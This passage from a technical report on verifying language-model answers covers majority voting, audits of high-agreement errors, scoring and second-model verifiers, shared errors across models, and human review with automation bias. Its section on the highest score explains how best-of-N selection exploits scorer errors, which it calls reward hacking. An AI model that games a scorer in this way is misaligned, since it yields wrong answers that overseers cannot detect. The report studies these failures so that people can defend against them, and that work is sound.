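| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.9% | 36.8% | 40.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.3% | 31.2% | 45.6 |

The gate reduced the number of samples by about a third but did not improve accuracy, and no other setting Bahuguna tried improved it meaningfully. Agreement was a weak guide to correctness for these models. When at least 75% of the samples agreed, the most common answer was right on 52.5% of questions for Qwen and only 28.6% for Llama. Llama did slightly better, at 30.4%, when agreement was below 50%, though its two groups contained only 35 and 79 questions, respectively.

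The entropy gate drew four samples, averaged the model's uncertainty (entropy) over all their tokens, and returned the most common answer if the average was low enough. On the 151 questions with the necessary data, its accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of a 64-sample vote for both models, even though Bahuguna had chosen the threshold on the same questions.

In the first version of the paper, Bahuguna blamed both failures on confidence that does not track correctness. Bahuguna withdrew that explanation for the entropy gate in the second version, because a typical output had about 600 tokens and only one of them was the answer, so the gate's average mostly measured how predictable the wording was. Bahuguna has no explanation for the agreement gate's failure.

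The third version corrected several numbers. It raised the accuracy that Qwen would have reached with a perfect gate, which uses the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question, from 48.2% to 48.6%. The corrected figure is still too high, by an estimated four points or so, because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number and to score the result. The paper also describes a separate comparison of ways to estimate the best number of samples as unsupported, because its results did not hold up reliably in 20 reruns. Three of the 50 questions set aside for exploration had also been mistakenly included in the 151 used to test the predictions. None of this changed the finding that voting lowered accuracy on most questions.

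The gate results are imprecise. With Qwen, on the 151 test questions, the agreement gate recovered an estimated 0.8% of the improvement that a perfect gate could have made over a fixed vote, but the 95% interval ran from −89% to 68%. The experiment found no benefit from gating these two models, but it can't rule one out.

### Changing the question or the model

If repeated samples agree too easily, a builder can try to provoke disagreement. Ding shuffled the answer options for 48 GPQA questions and asked GPT-4.1 mini again. The model chose the same content under every order for only 35% of the questions, so some of its original agreement reflected a preference for certain positions in the list. Among runs of the same model with at least 98% agreement, Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that a second run, usually with someone else's prompt, produced a different winner 17% of the time. Varying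 the prompt can therefore expose some errors that repeated sampling misses, though it requires extra runs. This approach has limits, since most of the errors GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 made in the finance tests remained after the alterations.

Disagreement between models can signal an error even when a model agrees with itself. Hamidieh and colleagues took two samples from each of five small models, instead of ten from one, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning between models. Among the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most, the wrong ones differed more from the other models' answers than the right ones did. This method needs no extra samples, but the operator has to run five models.

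How much a second model helps depends on whether it shares the first model's errors. In Tan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The overlap seems much larger in the newer finance tests. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong in 159 of 4,264 cases. If each model made such errors at its overall rate of just over 5%, it made about 220 to 230 of them, and the other model was also consistently wrong in roughly 70% of those cases. The two studies used different kinds of questions, so they don't establish a trend, but they show that a builder should measure the overlap before relying on a second model.

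### Auditing the answers that pass

The audit has to include high-agreement answers, because a reviewer who reads only low-agreement answers doesn't see the errors that pass the threshold. The auditor collects questions that resemble live requests and have known answers, runs them through the system with its normal prompt, temperature and number of samples, and applies the threshold. The report should give the share of answers that pass, the error rate among them, and the share of all errors that pass. For the finance tests, those figures would be 90%, 5.8% and 60%. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova also recommend reporting how many of the errors that pass were the same wrong answer in every sample.

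The figures should be reported separately for each kind of request. In the finance tests, 48% of the errors on the first-level analyst exam passed the threshold, compared with 83% of the errors on questions that required a calculation from financial tables. An operator who saw only the overall figure of 60% would trust agreement too much on the calculation questions.

The number of labelled answers determines how much the audit can prove. If the true error rate among accepted answers is 5.8%, a random sample of 25 will contain no errors about 22% of the time. A sample of 300 would typically contain about 17 errors, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 3.6% to 8.9%. If 300 accepted answers contain no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. These calculations count each question once, however many outputs the model sampled for it.

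The auditor should choose the threshold on one set of questions, measure the error rates on another, and repeat the measurement when the model or its settings change. When Althoubi fitted a combination of six confidence signals on Gemma 3 models and applied it to Olmo 3 models, it still ranked answers fairly well, but the average gap between its stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo 3 itself. A threshold such as "release above 90% confidence" would have had a very different error rate on Olmo 3 from the one measured on Gemma 3.

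Someone should also read every high-agreement error that the audit finds. In Ding's data, all four models in a comparison chose D on a question whose official answer was B. The models may share a misconception, or the answer key may be wrong, and their agreement doesn't show which. If the models are wrong, the question belongs in the tests that every later version has to pass. Live requests have no answer key, but people can audit a random sample of them for the same kind of error.

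## Adding a verifier: what it catches, what it costs and how it fails

When an audit of high-agreement answers finds repeated errors, the usual remedy is to add a verifier. How much it helps depends on what information it adds and how often it is wrong on the same questions as the generator.

### Four kinds of verifier

The kind of verifier that needs the fewest resources is a scoring model. Montgomery and colleagues built one from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a small network that outputs one number. They trained it to score right solutions above wrong ones, using 11,420 mathematics problems, each with right and wrong solutions from ten models. The scorer therefore contains information the generator may lack, but the only record it leaves of each judgment is a number.

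A judge that writes out its reasoning leaves a fuller record but takes much longer. Another option is to have a model write code that computes the answer and run it in an interpreter. The interpreter does the arithmetic exactly, but it cannot check whether the code fits the question. If a model misreads the duck-egg problem and writes (16 − 3) × 2, the program will print 26 every time. The last option is a second model, which can check the first model's solutions or solve the problem itself.

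| Verifier | What it adds | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | Patterns learned from graded solutions | 2% of the cost of generating 32 solutions |
| Written judgment | A step-by-step check and a reason | About 155% of that cost for one check per solution |
| Executed program | Exact computation | 8 programs on top of 16 samples, up to 60 seconds each to run |
| Second model | Different training | 8 samples from the second model on top of 16 |

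The first two rows come from tests by Montgomery and colleagues and the other two from experiments by Ma and Zhang, so they show the scale of each cost but not an exact ranking.

Outside mathematics, the gap in cost and speed between models that only score and models that write text can be even wider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares three low-priced language-model judges with Jev, a commercial classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. All four graded the same 5,003 items, such as whether an essay met a criterion. Jev took 29 seconds and cost about six cents. The language models cost 29 to 325 times as much and took 30 to 220 times as long. In 27 comparisons of accuracy, Jev was clearly better in four, clearly worse in four, and not clearly different in the other 19.

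### What checking costs

Montgomery and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations used to generate and check solutions to AIME 2025, a set of competition problems. Generating 32 solutions with a 32-billion-parameter model took about 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations per problem. Scoring all 32 took 4.1 × 10¹⁴, or 2.0% of that. Having a verifier trained from the same model write one check of each solution took 3.1 × 10¹⁶, more than generating the solutions.

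The scorer took little compute, but it chose less accurately than a plain vote on three of four problem sets. The table gives accuracy in percent with 32 samples.

| Selection rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Highest score | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Vote weighted by score | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
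| Average score, with a penalty for rare answers | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

The last two rules combine the scores with the vote. The weighted vote uses the verifier's scores in place of a confidence signal. The other rule gives each answer a the value

(average score of a) − 0.5 · ln N / (nₐ + 1)

where N is the number of samples and nₐ is the number that gave a.

In the duck-egg example, a faulty solution ending in 14 could win best-of-N with a score of 0.97. A weighted vote and the penalty rule both make it harder for one overrated sample to win. The three samples ending in 18 scored 0.90, 0.85 and 0.95, so a weighted vote gives 18 a total of 2.70, against 0.97 for 14. The penalty rule also returns 18, by 0.70 to 0.57.

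That protection also makes a popular wrong answer harder to overturn. In the other duck-egg run, four samples ended in 26 and one in 18. Suppose a good scorer gives the one correct solution 0.95 and each wrong one 0.25. The weighted vote still returns 26, because the four low scores add up to 1.00. The penalty rule returns 18, because it averages the scores instead of adding them. Two combinations with almost the same accuracy in the table can therefore treat a repeated error differently, and a builder should test both on cases where most samples share a wrong answer.

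The gains over voting are modest. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the penalty rule's 2.5-point gain amounts to less than one problem. Montgomery and colleagues' narrow error margins reflect only the variation from redrawing samples for the same problems, so they don't show how the result would change with new problems. But the combined rules beat the vote on all four sets and need only 2% more computing.

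Written checks can still score higher than the combined rules when enough computation is available. With two checks per solution, the most efficient setting, they did so only above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly the computation needed to generate 35 solutions. That takes about 22.5 minutes per problem on a single high-end graphics chip. With a limit of 13.8 minutes, the combined rules scored 15.3 points higher because they left nearly all of that time for generating solutions.

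Singhi and colleagues had already found that written verification looks far better when nobody counts its cost. If each of S solutions gets V checks, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost in units of one solution is

S · (1 + λV)

The study's trained verifier wrote up to 32 checks per solution, each up to twice the solution's length. If generating one solution takes one unit of computing, generating and fully checking four takes 4 × (1 + 32 × 2) = 260 units, enough to generate 260 solutions for a vote. On 128 competition problems with Llama 3.1 8B, the verifier matched voting with a quarter as many solutions but needed eight times the computing. To beat voting's best result by 3.8%, it needed 128 times as much computing as voting.

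A verifier's benefit also depends on how hard the problem is. On the hardest problems, Singhi and colleagues' verifier improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms, so an operator could save money by using written checks only for difficult requests. But the system must first identify those requests, and if it does so by looking for low agreement among samples, it will miss the hard questions that all the samples get wrong in the same way.

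Both studies are about how to get the most right answers from a fixed budget. An operator who mainly wants to catch repeated errors has a different goal, and skipping checks to pay for more votes does nothing to expose those errors.

### Which wrong votes a verifier can rescue

A verifier can correct a wrong vote only if at least one of the samples is right. Ma and Zhang measured how often this happens. They gave 150 questions from five recent mathematics contests to three open-weight reasoning models and took a vote over 16 samples. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, at least one sample was right in only 43% of cases (95% interval, 32% to 56%), so even a perfect verifier would have left more than half of the errors on these questions uncorrected.

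Ma and Zhang therefore focused on methods that produce new answers. For each question they collected eight further attempts and replaced the vote's answer only if at least five, six, seven or all eight agreed on a different one. The attempts came from the same model reasoning again, from programs it wrote and an interpreter ran, or from a second model. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, which is rescues minus regressions per 100 cases. Each of the last two columns averages three pairs of models.

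| Agreement required | Same model, more reasoning | Executed programs | More accurate second model | Less accurate second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | +0.74 | +2.15 | +8.59 | −1.19 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.15 | +2.59 | +5.03 | −0.67 |
| 7 of 8 | 0 | +2.52 | +3.19 | +0.22 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | +1.70 | +0.30 | +0.52 |

More reasoning by the same model replaced the vote's answer in only 1% of cases at the loosest setting and never at the two strictest. When the vote was wrong, five or more of the new attempts gave the same wrong answer 31% of the time, and in most other cases the attempts split among several answers.

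Executed programs corrected more answers than they spoiled at every setting. Requiring six matching programs instead of five reduced corrections only from 2.81 to 2.59 per 100 cases, while spoiled answers fell from 0.67 to none. At the loosest setting, the programs repeated a wrong vote's answer in 11% of cases, about a third as often as further reasoning did. A smaller test suggests that the benefit came from running the code. Ma and Zhang took the same programs from one model and either executed them or asked the model to predict what they would print. Prediction changed no answers. Execution raised accuracy by 3.3 points, but all the changes came from five questions.

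Programs help only when the model can write one that works. At the strictest setting, 67% of the wrong votes survived because too few of the eight programs gave a usable answer. A program that runs may also solve the wrong problem. The lack of regressions doesn't prove the method is safe, because the programs that agreed unanimously changed answers on only eight distinct questions.

The stronger model's own accuracy explains the results in the second-model columns, which look the most impressive. DeepSeek's R1-8B alone was right 69.6% of the time. With Qwen3-30B as the second model, the combination reached about 83.6%, using 16 samples from the first model and eight from the second. A vote over those same eight Qwen samples was right 84.0% of the time, so the builder would have done as well by dropping the weaker model. Ma and Zhang did not establish an advantage over using the better model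 alone in any of the six pairings.

They also tested verifiers that only select answers. When each model judged its own top five answers four times, requiring unanimous verdicts added 0.1 points. A stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, added 4.9 points on one set of R1-8B's answers but lost 1.1 on another, so it isn't clear how much an operator should expect it to help.

Another way to deal with missing answers is to use the verifier before the samples are finished. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model propose one reasoning step at a time. One scorer estimates whether the step is correct, and another whether a solution that starts this way will succeed. The software accepts the step with a probability based on both scores and otherwise has the model generate a new one, up to five times. Several solutions built this way then go to an ordinary vote.

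This method can reach answers that the model would rarely produce unaided, and on average it beat the alternatives in Fadeeva and colleagues' tests. The random acceptance is deliberate, because a search that always keeps the highest-scoring steps can steer every solution towards the same flaw in the scorer, making the final vote unanimous. The reported savings count only the tokens the generator writes and leave out the scorers, which in the main tests had more than four times as many parameters as the generator.

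### Why the highest score is misleading

A score combines a sample's quality with the scorer's error. The sample with the highest score is likely to be good, but its score is also likely to include a large error in its favor. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse. If every bidder guesses an item's value and the highest guess wins, the winner has probably overestimated it.

Suppose quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that a sample whose score is s points above average has an expected quality advantage of

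s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, on average half of any lead in score is error. With both variances set to 1, the best-scoring of 16 samples has an expected score about 2.5 above the mean, but its expected quality is only about 1.25 above. With 1,000 samples, the expected score is 4.6 above and the expected quality 2.3. The gap between score and quality widens as samples are added, but quality still rises, so this kind of noise never makes extra samples harmful.

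Scoring errors cause harm only if they are concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose one sample in 1,000 has a wrong answer but gets the top score because of some feature, such as an especially confident layout. Such a sample appears and wins 1.6% of the time with 16 samples, 40% with 512 and 63% with 1,000. This is reward hacking without training or intent, because the generator is unchanged and drawing more samples makes it more likely that one will trigger the scorer's mistake.

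Gao and colleagues measured the effect using one model as a stand-in for human judges, since collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive. This "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled pairs of outputs. The labels then served to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the researchers selected outputs by the smaller models' scores. The gold score first rose and then fell as N grew. It fitted the curve

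R(d) = d · (α − βd), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

α describes how quickly selection helps at first, and β how quickly the scorer's errors catch up. The peak is at d = α/(2β). They chose the formula using samples of up to 1,000 and then found that it predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. Because d grows so slowly, the decline can be slow too: with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at about 147 samples and returns to its starting level only at about 24 million.

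The gold model is also a model, so these curves show how one scorer's judgments depart from another's. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a similar setup with a much larger gold model, of 70 billion parameters, and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. Its newer formula accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the scorer and explains 97% to 99% of the variation in its experiments. The formula is useful for deciding how much data to collect, but an operator can't use either formula to find a particular scorer's peak without measurements on that scorer.

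### How many turning points there can be

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a theorem about the shape of the curve. They replace each score with its percentile u, from 0 for the lowest possible score to 1 for the highest. The highest of N random percentiles has density N·u^(N−1), so if q(u) is the average quality of outputs at percentile u, the expected quality after selection is

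f(N) = ∫ q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

Under the theorem, f either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. The main conditions are that raising N shifts the selected outputs smoothly towards higher scores, which best-of-N does, and that quality is bounded and never negative. Scores must also be free of ties, so the theorem does not cover a test that can only pass or fail. Khalaf and colleagues call the theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but they list four possible shapes: quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall, and only the last of these is reward hacking.

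As they state it, the theorem is too broad. Suppose that outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles are right, that the top 0.1% are also right, and that all the others are wrong. This satisfies every condition, and accuracy works out as

f(N) = 0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.999^N

A single sample is right 40% of the time, the best of three 61%, the best of 50 5%, and the best of 1,000 63%, so the curve turns twice. The proof has a gap because it applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with N. The conclusion holds if q(u) has at most one turning point, for instance if quality rises with the score up to some level and then declines.

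That extra condition is plausible for many scorers, but nobody can check it from the scores alone. The condition matters because Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for a single peak. HedgeTune also needs true quality ratings for a set of outputs, so it calibrates a scorer against an outside standard and can't replace that standard. A builder with such ratings can calculate accuracy at several values of N and look at the whole curve.

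The tuning can also make the selection more random instead of reducing N. The software then picks sample i with probability proportional to e^(λ · scoreᵢ). At λ = 0 it picks at random, and as λ grows it gets closer to always picking the highest-scoring sample. In a simulation where the scorer misjudged only the top 5% of outputs, the best λ gave about 10% higher quality than plain best-of-N from roughly 50 samples onwards.

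### Penalizing unusual outputs

If the scorer's worst mistakes involve outputs unlike those it was trained on, the software can subtract points for being unusual. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network on ordinary outputs to predict the reward model's internal activations. The network predicts well for familiar outputs and badly for strange ones, so its prediction error measures strangeness. The adjusted score is

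score − λ · (prediction error)

Training the network requires prompts and the generator's outputs, but no labels. Running it takes about as much compute as running the reward model again. Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 samples from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and trained the network only on outputs for the school word problems in GSM8K. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best N and at 512 samples.

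| Selection rule | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

In the first row, reward hacking cut accuracy on BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, from a peak of 17.3% to almost zero when a reward model selected the outputs. The penalty prevented most of the damage on GSM8K and some of it elsewhere.

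Surprisingly, choosing the most ordinary output without consulting the score (second row) beat the combination on two of the three sets, so the reward model made the choice worse there. Using the penalty alone is similar to picking the most typical text, which needs no evaluator, and it has the same weakness. A wrong answer that the model gives in most of its samples is ordinary by definition, so the penalty barely affects it. Yu and colleagues' method protects against rare outputs with inflated scores, but an operator worried about repeated errors needs another safeguard. Their main results don't include a majority vote, which would be the natural comparison on problems with short answers.

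### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A model from a different developer is the obvious check on repeated errors, but published estimates of how often models share errors differ enormously.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used data from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Across 349 models on the other, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. The overlap was higher when the two models shared a developer or an architecture, and when both were more accurate.

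Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion about capability using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also studied judges that marked free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. The judge therefore ranked the weaker model higher, favouring the one more like itself, and apparently approved many wrong answers. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy.

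Tan and colleagues found an overlap of only 9.6% in self-consistent errors. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' figure because the two count different things. Suppose a first model makes 100 self-consistent errors, and a second model gets 40 of those questions wrong. On 24 of the 40 it gives the first model's wrong answer, and on 10 of those 24 it does so in every sample. Kim and colleagues' method would give 60%, the 24 matching answers out of the 40 questions both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues' method would give 10%, the 10 consistent matches out of the first model's 100 errors.

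The answer format also affects how often two models give the same wrong answer. Two models that guess will often give the same answer to a multiple-choice question, but rarely to the free-form questions Tan and colleagues used. On a true-or-false question, two models that are both wrong always match. If some of the matches in Kim and colleagues' data reflect real overlap and the rest are chance, the real overlap is about 40% on the first leaderboard and 34% on the second, so the number of options explains much of the gap between the match rates of 60% and 42%. Tan and colleagues also report their figure for only one pair of models, one much larger than the other.

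A newer study shows why choosing a verifier by its developer is a weak strategy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge the same true or false claims. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

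If two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while halving one model's error rate and keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 6.3%. In this example, making the second model more accurate helps more than making its errors less correlated with the first model's.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same. They used two kinds of probe to read each model's verdict from its internal state. With one kind, pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With the other kind, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The shared error rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models matters far more than whether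 they come from different companies. On average, disagreement exposed only about two fifths of the better model's errors. The study covers models that judge fixed claims, and the overlap may differ when one model reads another's full solution.

The most recent example, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote among all 15 was right on only 84.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. On the questions that models missed, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That average is inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed, because those count as 100% agreement.

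Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, so Manrique and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that it does not help. It lost to the best four partly because weak models had as many votes as strong ones. Shared errors also made the vote much less accurate. The models were right 74.6% of the time on average, and if their errors had been independent, a majority of 15 models with that average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time.

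Rao and Callison-Burch found that language-model judges shared Jev's errors most often when Jev was most confident, which is where an operator would most want a second opinion. The judges repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Because of this overlap, sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, though it did save money. Many of these items ask for ratings on a scale, on which human raters often disagree too, so some of the shared "errors" may reflect stricter use of the scale rather than misjudgment.

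### Testing a verifier's independence

None of these studies measures how often a particular verifier accepts the wrong answers that a particular generator gives every time. An operator needs to know this rate and can measure it directly. The overlap between the two models' own answers is a poor substitute, because a model that would never have written 26 may still accept it when it reads a fluent solution.

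The test can use the same labelled questions and settings as an audit of high-agreement answers. The operator selects the questions on which all the samples agree, and the verifier assesses those answers as it would in use, without the answer key. The main result is the share of unanimous wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

Suppose a test has 2,000 questions and the generator is unanimous on 1,400 of them, with 80 wrong. It gets another 200 wrong without being unanimous. The invented results might look like this:

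| Generator's answer | Number | Verifier accepts | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and wrong | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Wrong, not unanimous | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Unanimous and right | 1,320 | 1,254 | 95% |

The verifier misses 60% of the errors that agreement can't expose, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 70%. It catches the other 32 but also rejects 66 right answers, as the last row shows, so about a third of its alarms on unanimous answers are genuine. Pooling all the wrong answers would lower the miss rate to 35%, but that figure includes the second group, which an operator could already have caught by looking at agreement.

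A verifier may accept many unanimous errors because it shares the generator's misconception or because the questions are hard to check. To tell which, the operator can show the verifier a different wrong answer to the same question. If it rejects 14 for the duck eggs and accepts 26, it probably makes the same mistake as the generator. If it accepts both, it can't check the problem. The generator's own verdicts are a useful baseline, since a second model that accepts nearly as many of the unanimous errors as the generator does adds little besides cost.

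The verifier must also be able to reject every sample. If every sample gives the answer 26, best-of-N returns 26 however low the scores are. A scoring model can therefore reject answers only if it has a minimum score, which the operator should set using separate questions.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a partial check for shared errors when there is no answer key. The operator writes claims in opposite pairs, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", exactly one of which is true. If two models each accept both claims in a pair, they must have accepted the same false one. In their tests, up to 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and an operator could prove a shared error rate of up to 11% from these contradictions alone. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one does not contradict itself, so the check misses the error, and the more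 consistent a verifier is, the larger the share of its errors that take this form. A result near zero is therefore not evidence that the models' errors are independent, and only labelled questions can provide that evidence.

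## Adding human review

Testing whether a verifier shares a model's mistakes requires labelled questions, and people usually write the labels. People can also review live outputs, but how much of the missing external check this restores depends on which outputs they see and how often they notice errors.

### Which outputs reach a person

Operators can arrange human review in three main ways. Under full approval, a person must accept each output before the system releases it. Under flagged review, the system releases most outputs by itself and sends a person only those that trigger a warning, such as low agreement. In a random audit, software picks outputs at random for a person to check, usually after release.

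| Arrangement | What it can find | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval | Any error the reviewer recognizes, before anyone acts on it | Errors the reviewer doesn't recognize, and patterns spread over several reviewers |
| Flagged review | Errors that set off the warning, before release | Every error that sets off no warning |
| Random audit | How common errors are, including unanimous ones | Most individual errors, and kinds too rare to enter the sample |

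Reviewing only flagged answers focuses reviewers' time where errors are most likely. But if answers are flagged only when the model's samples disagree, reviewers never see the errors that all the samples share. Suppose a system answers 1,000 requests with five samples each. The samples agree on 900 requests, and 45 of those answers are wrong. They disagree on the other 100, and 30 of those answers are wrong. Reviewers who check all 100 flagged answers without making a mistake will find 30 of the 75 errors. The other 45 are sent to users without review.

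The review records would also mislead the operator about unanimous answers, which account for 60% of the errors in this example. That is about the share of errors that passed the consistency threshold in the finance tests by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova. The records would list only 30 errors, all from split votes, making unanimous answers look safe.

A random audit of 100 of the 1,000 outputs would find only seven or eight errors, so it would prevent less harm than flagged review. But four or five of those errors would come from unanimous votes. An operator who can review 100 outputs could choose 60 with split votes and pick 40 at random from those with unanimous votes. Those 40 would have an 87% chance of including at least one error.

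Maiorano describes a team that used both flagged and sampled review for its marketing assistant. Its analysts routinely reviewed flagged outputs, such as those with low confidence. A separate study used 60 test cases, 20 that the automatic release gate had failed and 40 that it had passed. A judge model rejected nine of the passed cases for faults such as cut-off answers, invented product features and replies in the wrong language. A team that reviewed only the failed cases would have missed all nine.

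Under full approval, someone reviews every unanimous error, but only one at a time. If four reviewers each correct a 26 to an 18, none of them has much reason to suspect that the model keeps making the same mistake.

### How often reviewers notice errors

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. In aviation and monitoring tasks, it has led people to follow wrong advice and overlook problems that the automation failed to flag. Reviewers can also lose skill. In one clinical study the report cites, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by 6% three months after they began working with it.

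Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what happens when rejecting an AI's suggestion takes effort. They asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check ten greenhouse gas figures each against tables from company reports. The screen attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had prepared them and planted the errors. All participants could mark a figure as incorrect, and a randomly chosen half also had to correct any figure they marked. The results cover the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

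Participants who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though this difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors. The extra work therefore made people less willing to object but no worse at the task overall. That reluctance is a problem for an operator who wants to find rare errors. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones the first group rejects.

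The share of errors participants caught depended much more on the type of error than on the extra work. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the task's definitions. A model's repeated errors may often be of this last type, since a misapplied rule can produce a plausible answer every time.

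A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't clearly help. Bengio and colleagues report that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later, but in this experiment it made no real difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. Among the 1,230 participants who had completed a survey beforehand, those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors. No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment can't separate errors people missed because they trusted the AI from errors they would have missed anyway.

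Experts miss many errors too. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, from 1 to 5. The experts then saw an AI's score and reasoning for each rating, recorded how much they agreed with it, and could revise their own rating. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which produced 26 usable planted errors.

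The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They revised their own ratings for 21% of the planted errors and 17% of the correct scores.

This reluctance protected the experts from the planted errors. The published percentages imply that the experts moved only about 11 of 312 ratings towards a planted score. But it also means the final ratings show little of the experts' doubts about the AI. An operator who logs only final decisions would have no record of those doubts, so the log should also include the reviewer's opinion of the AI's output.

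The 44% figure may not carry over to other work. These experts formed their own opinions before seeing the AI's, and they were told to verify its scores. More than a fifth of the scores were planted errors, and reviewers may be less alert when only one output in 100 contains an error. On the other hand, errors in arithmetic are easier to settle than disagreements about teaching quality, which is partly a matter of taste.

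Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. If two people each caught 44% of errors independently, together they would catch 69%. But one of the biology videos placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation in their first ratings, while the AI flagged it. One expert commented that they didn't know enough to judge the point.

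Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. In Maiorano's study, two people judged the 60 cases without seeing the gate's verdicts, and they agreed on 83.3%. That sounds high, but both accepted most of the responses, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The published figures imply that one evaluator accepted 48 responses and the other 54. At those rates, chance alone would produce 74% agreement, so κ is (0.833 − 0.74)/0.26, or 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 14 responses that at least one evaluator rejected, both rejected only four. The estimate is rough because there were just 60 cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.7. But a team that hired only one of the two evaluators would have counted either 12 bad responses or six.

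### How many outputs an audit needs

Suppose a share p of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch a share c of the errors they see. A random audit of n outputs catches at least one error with probability

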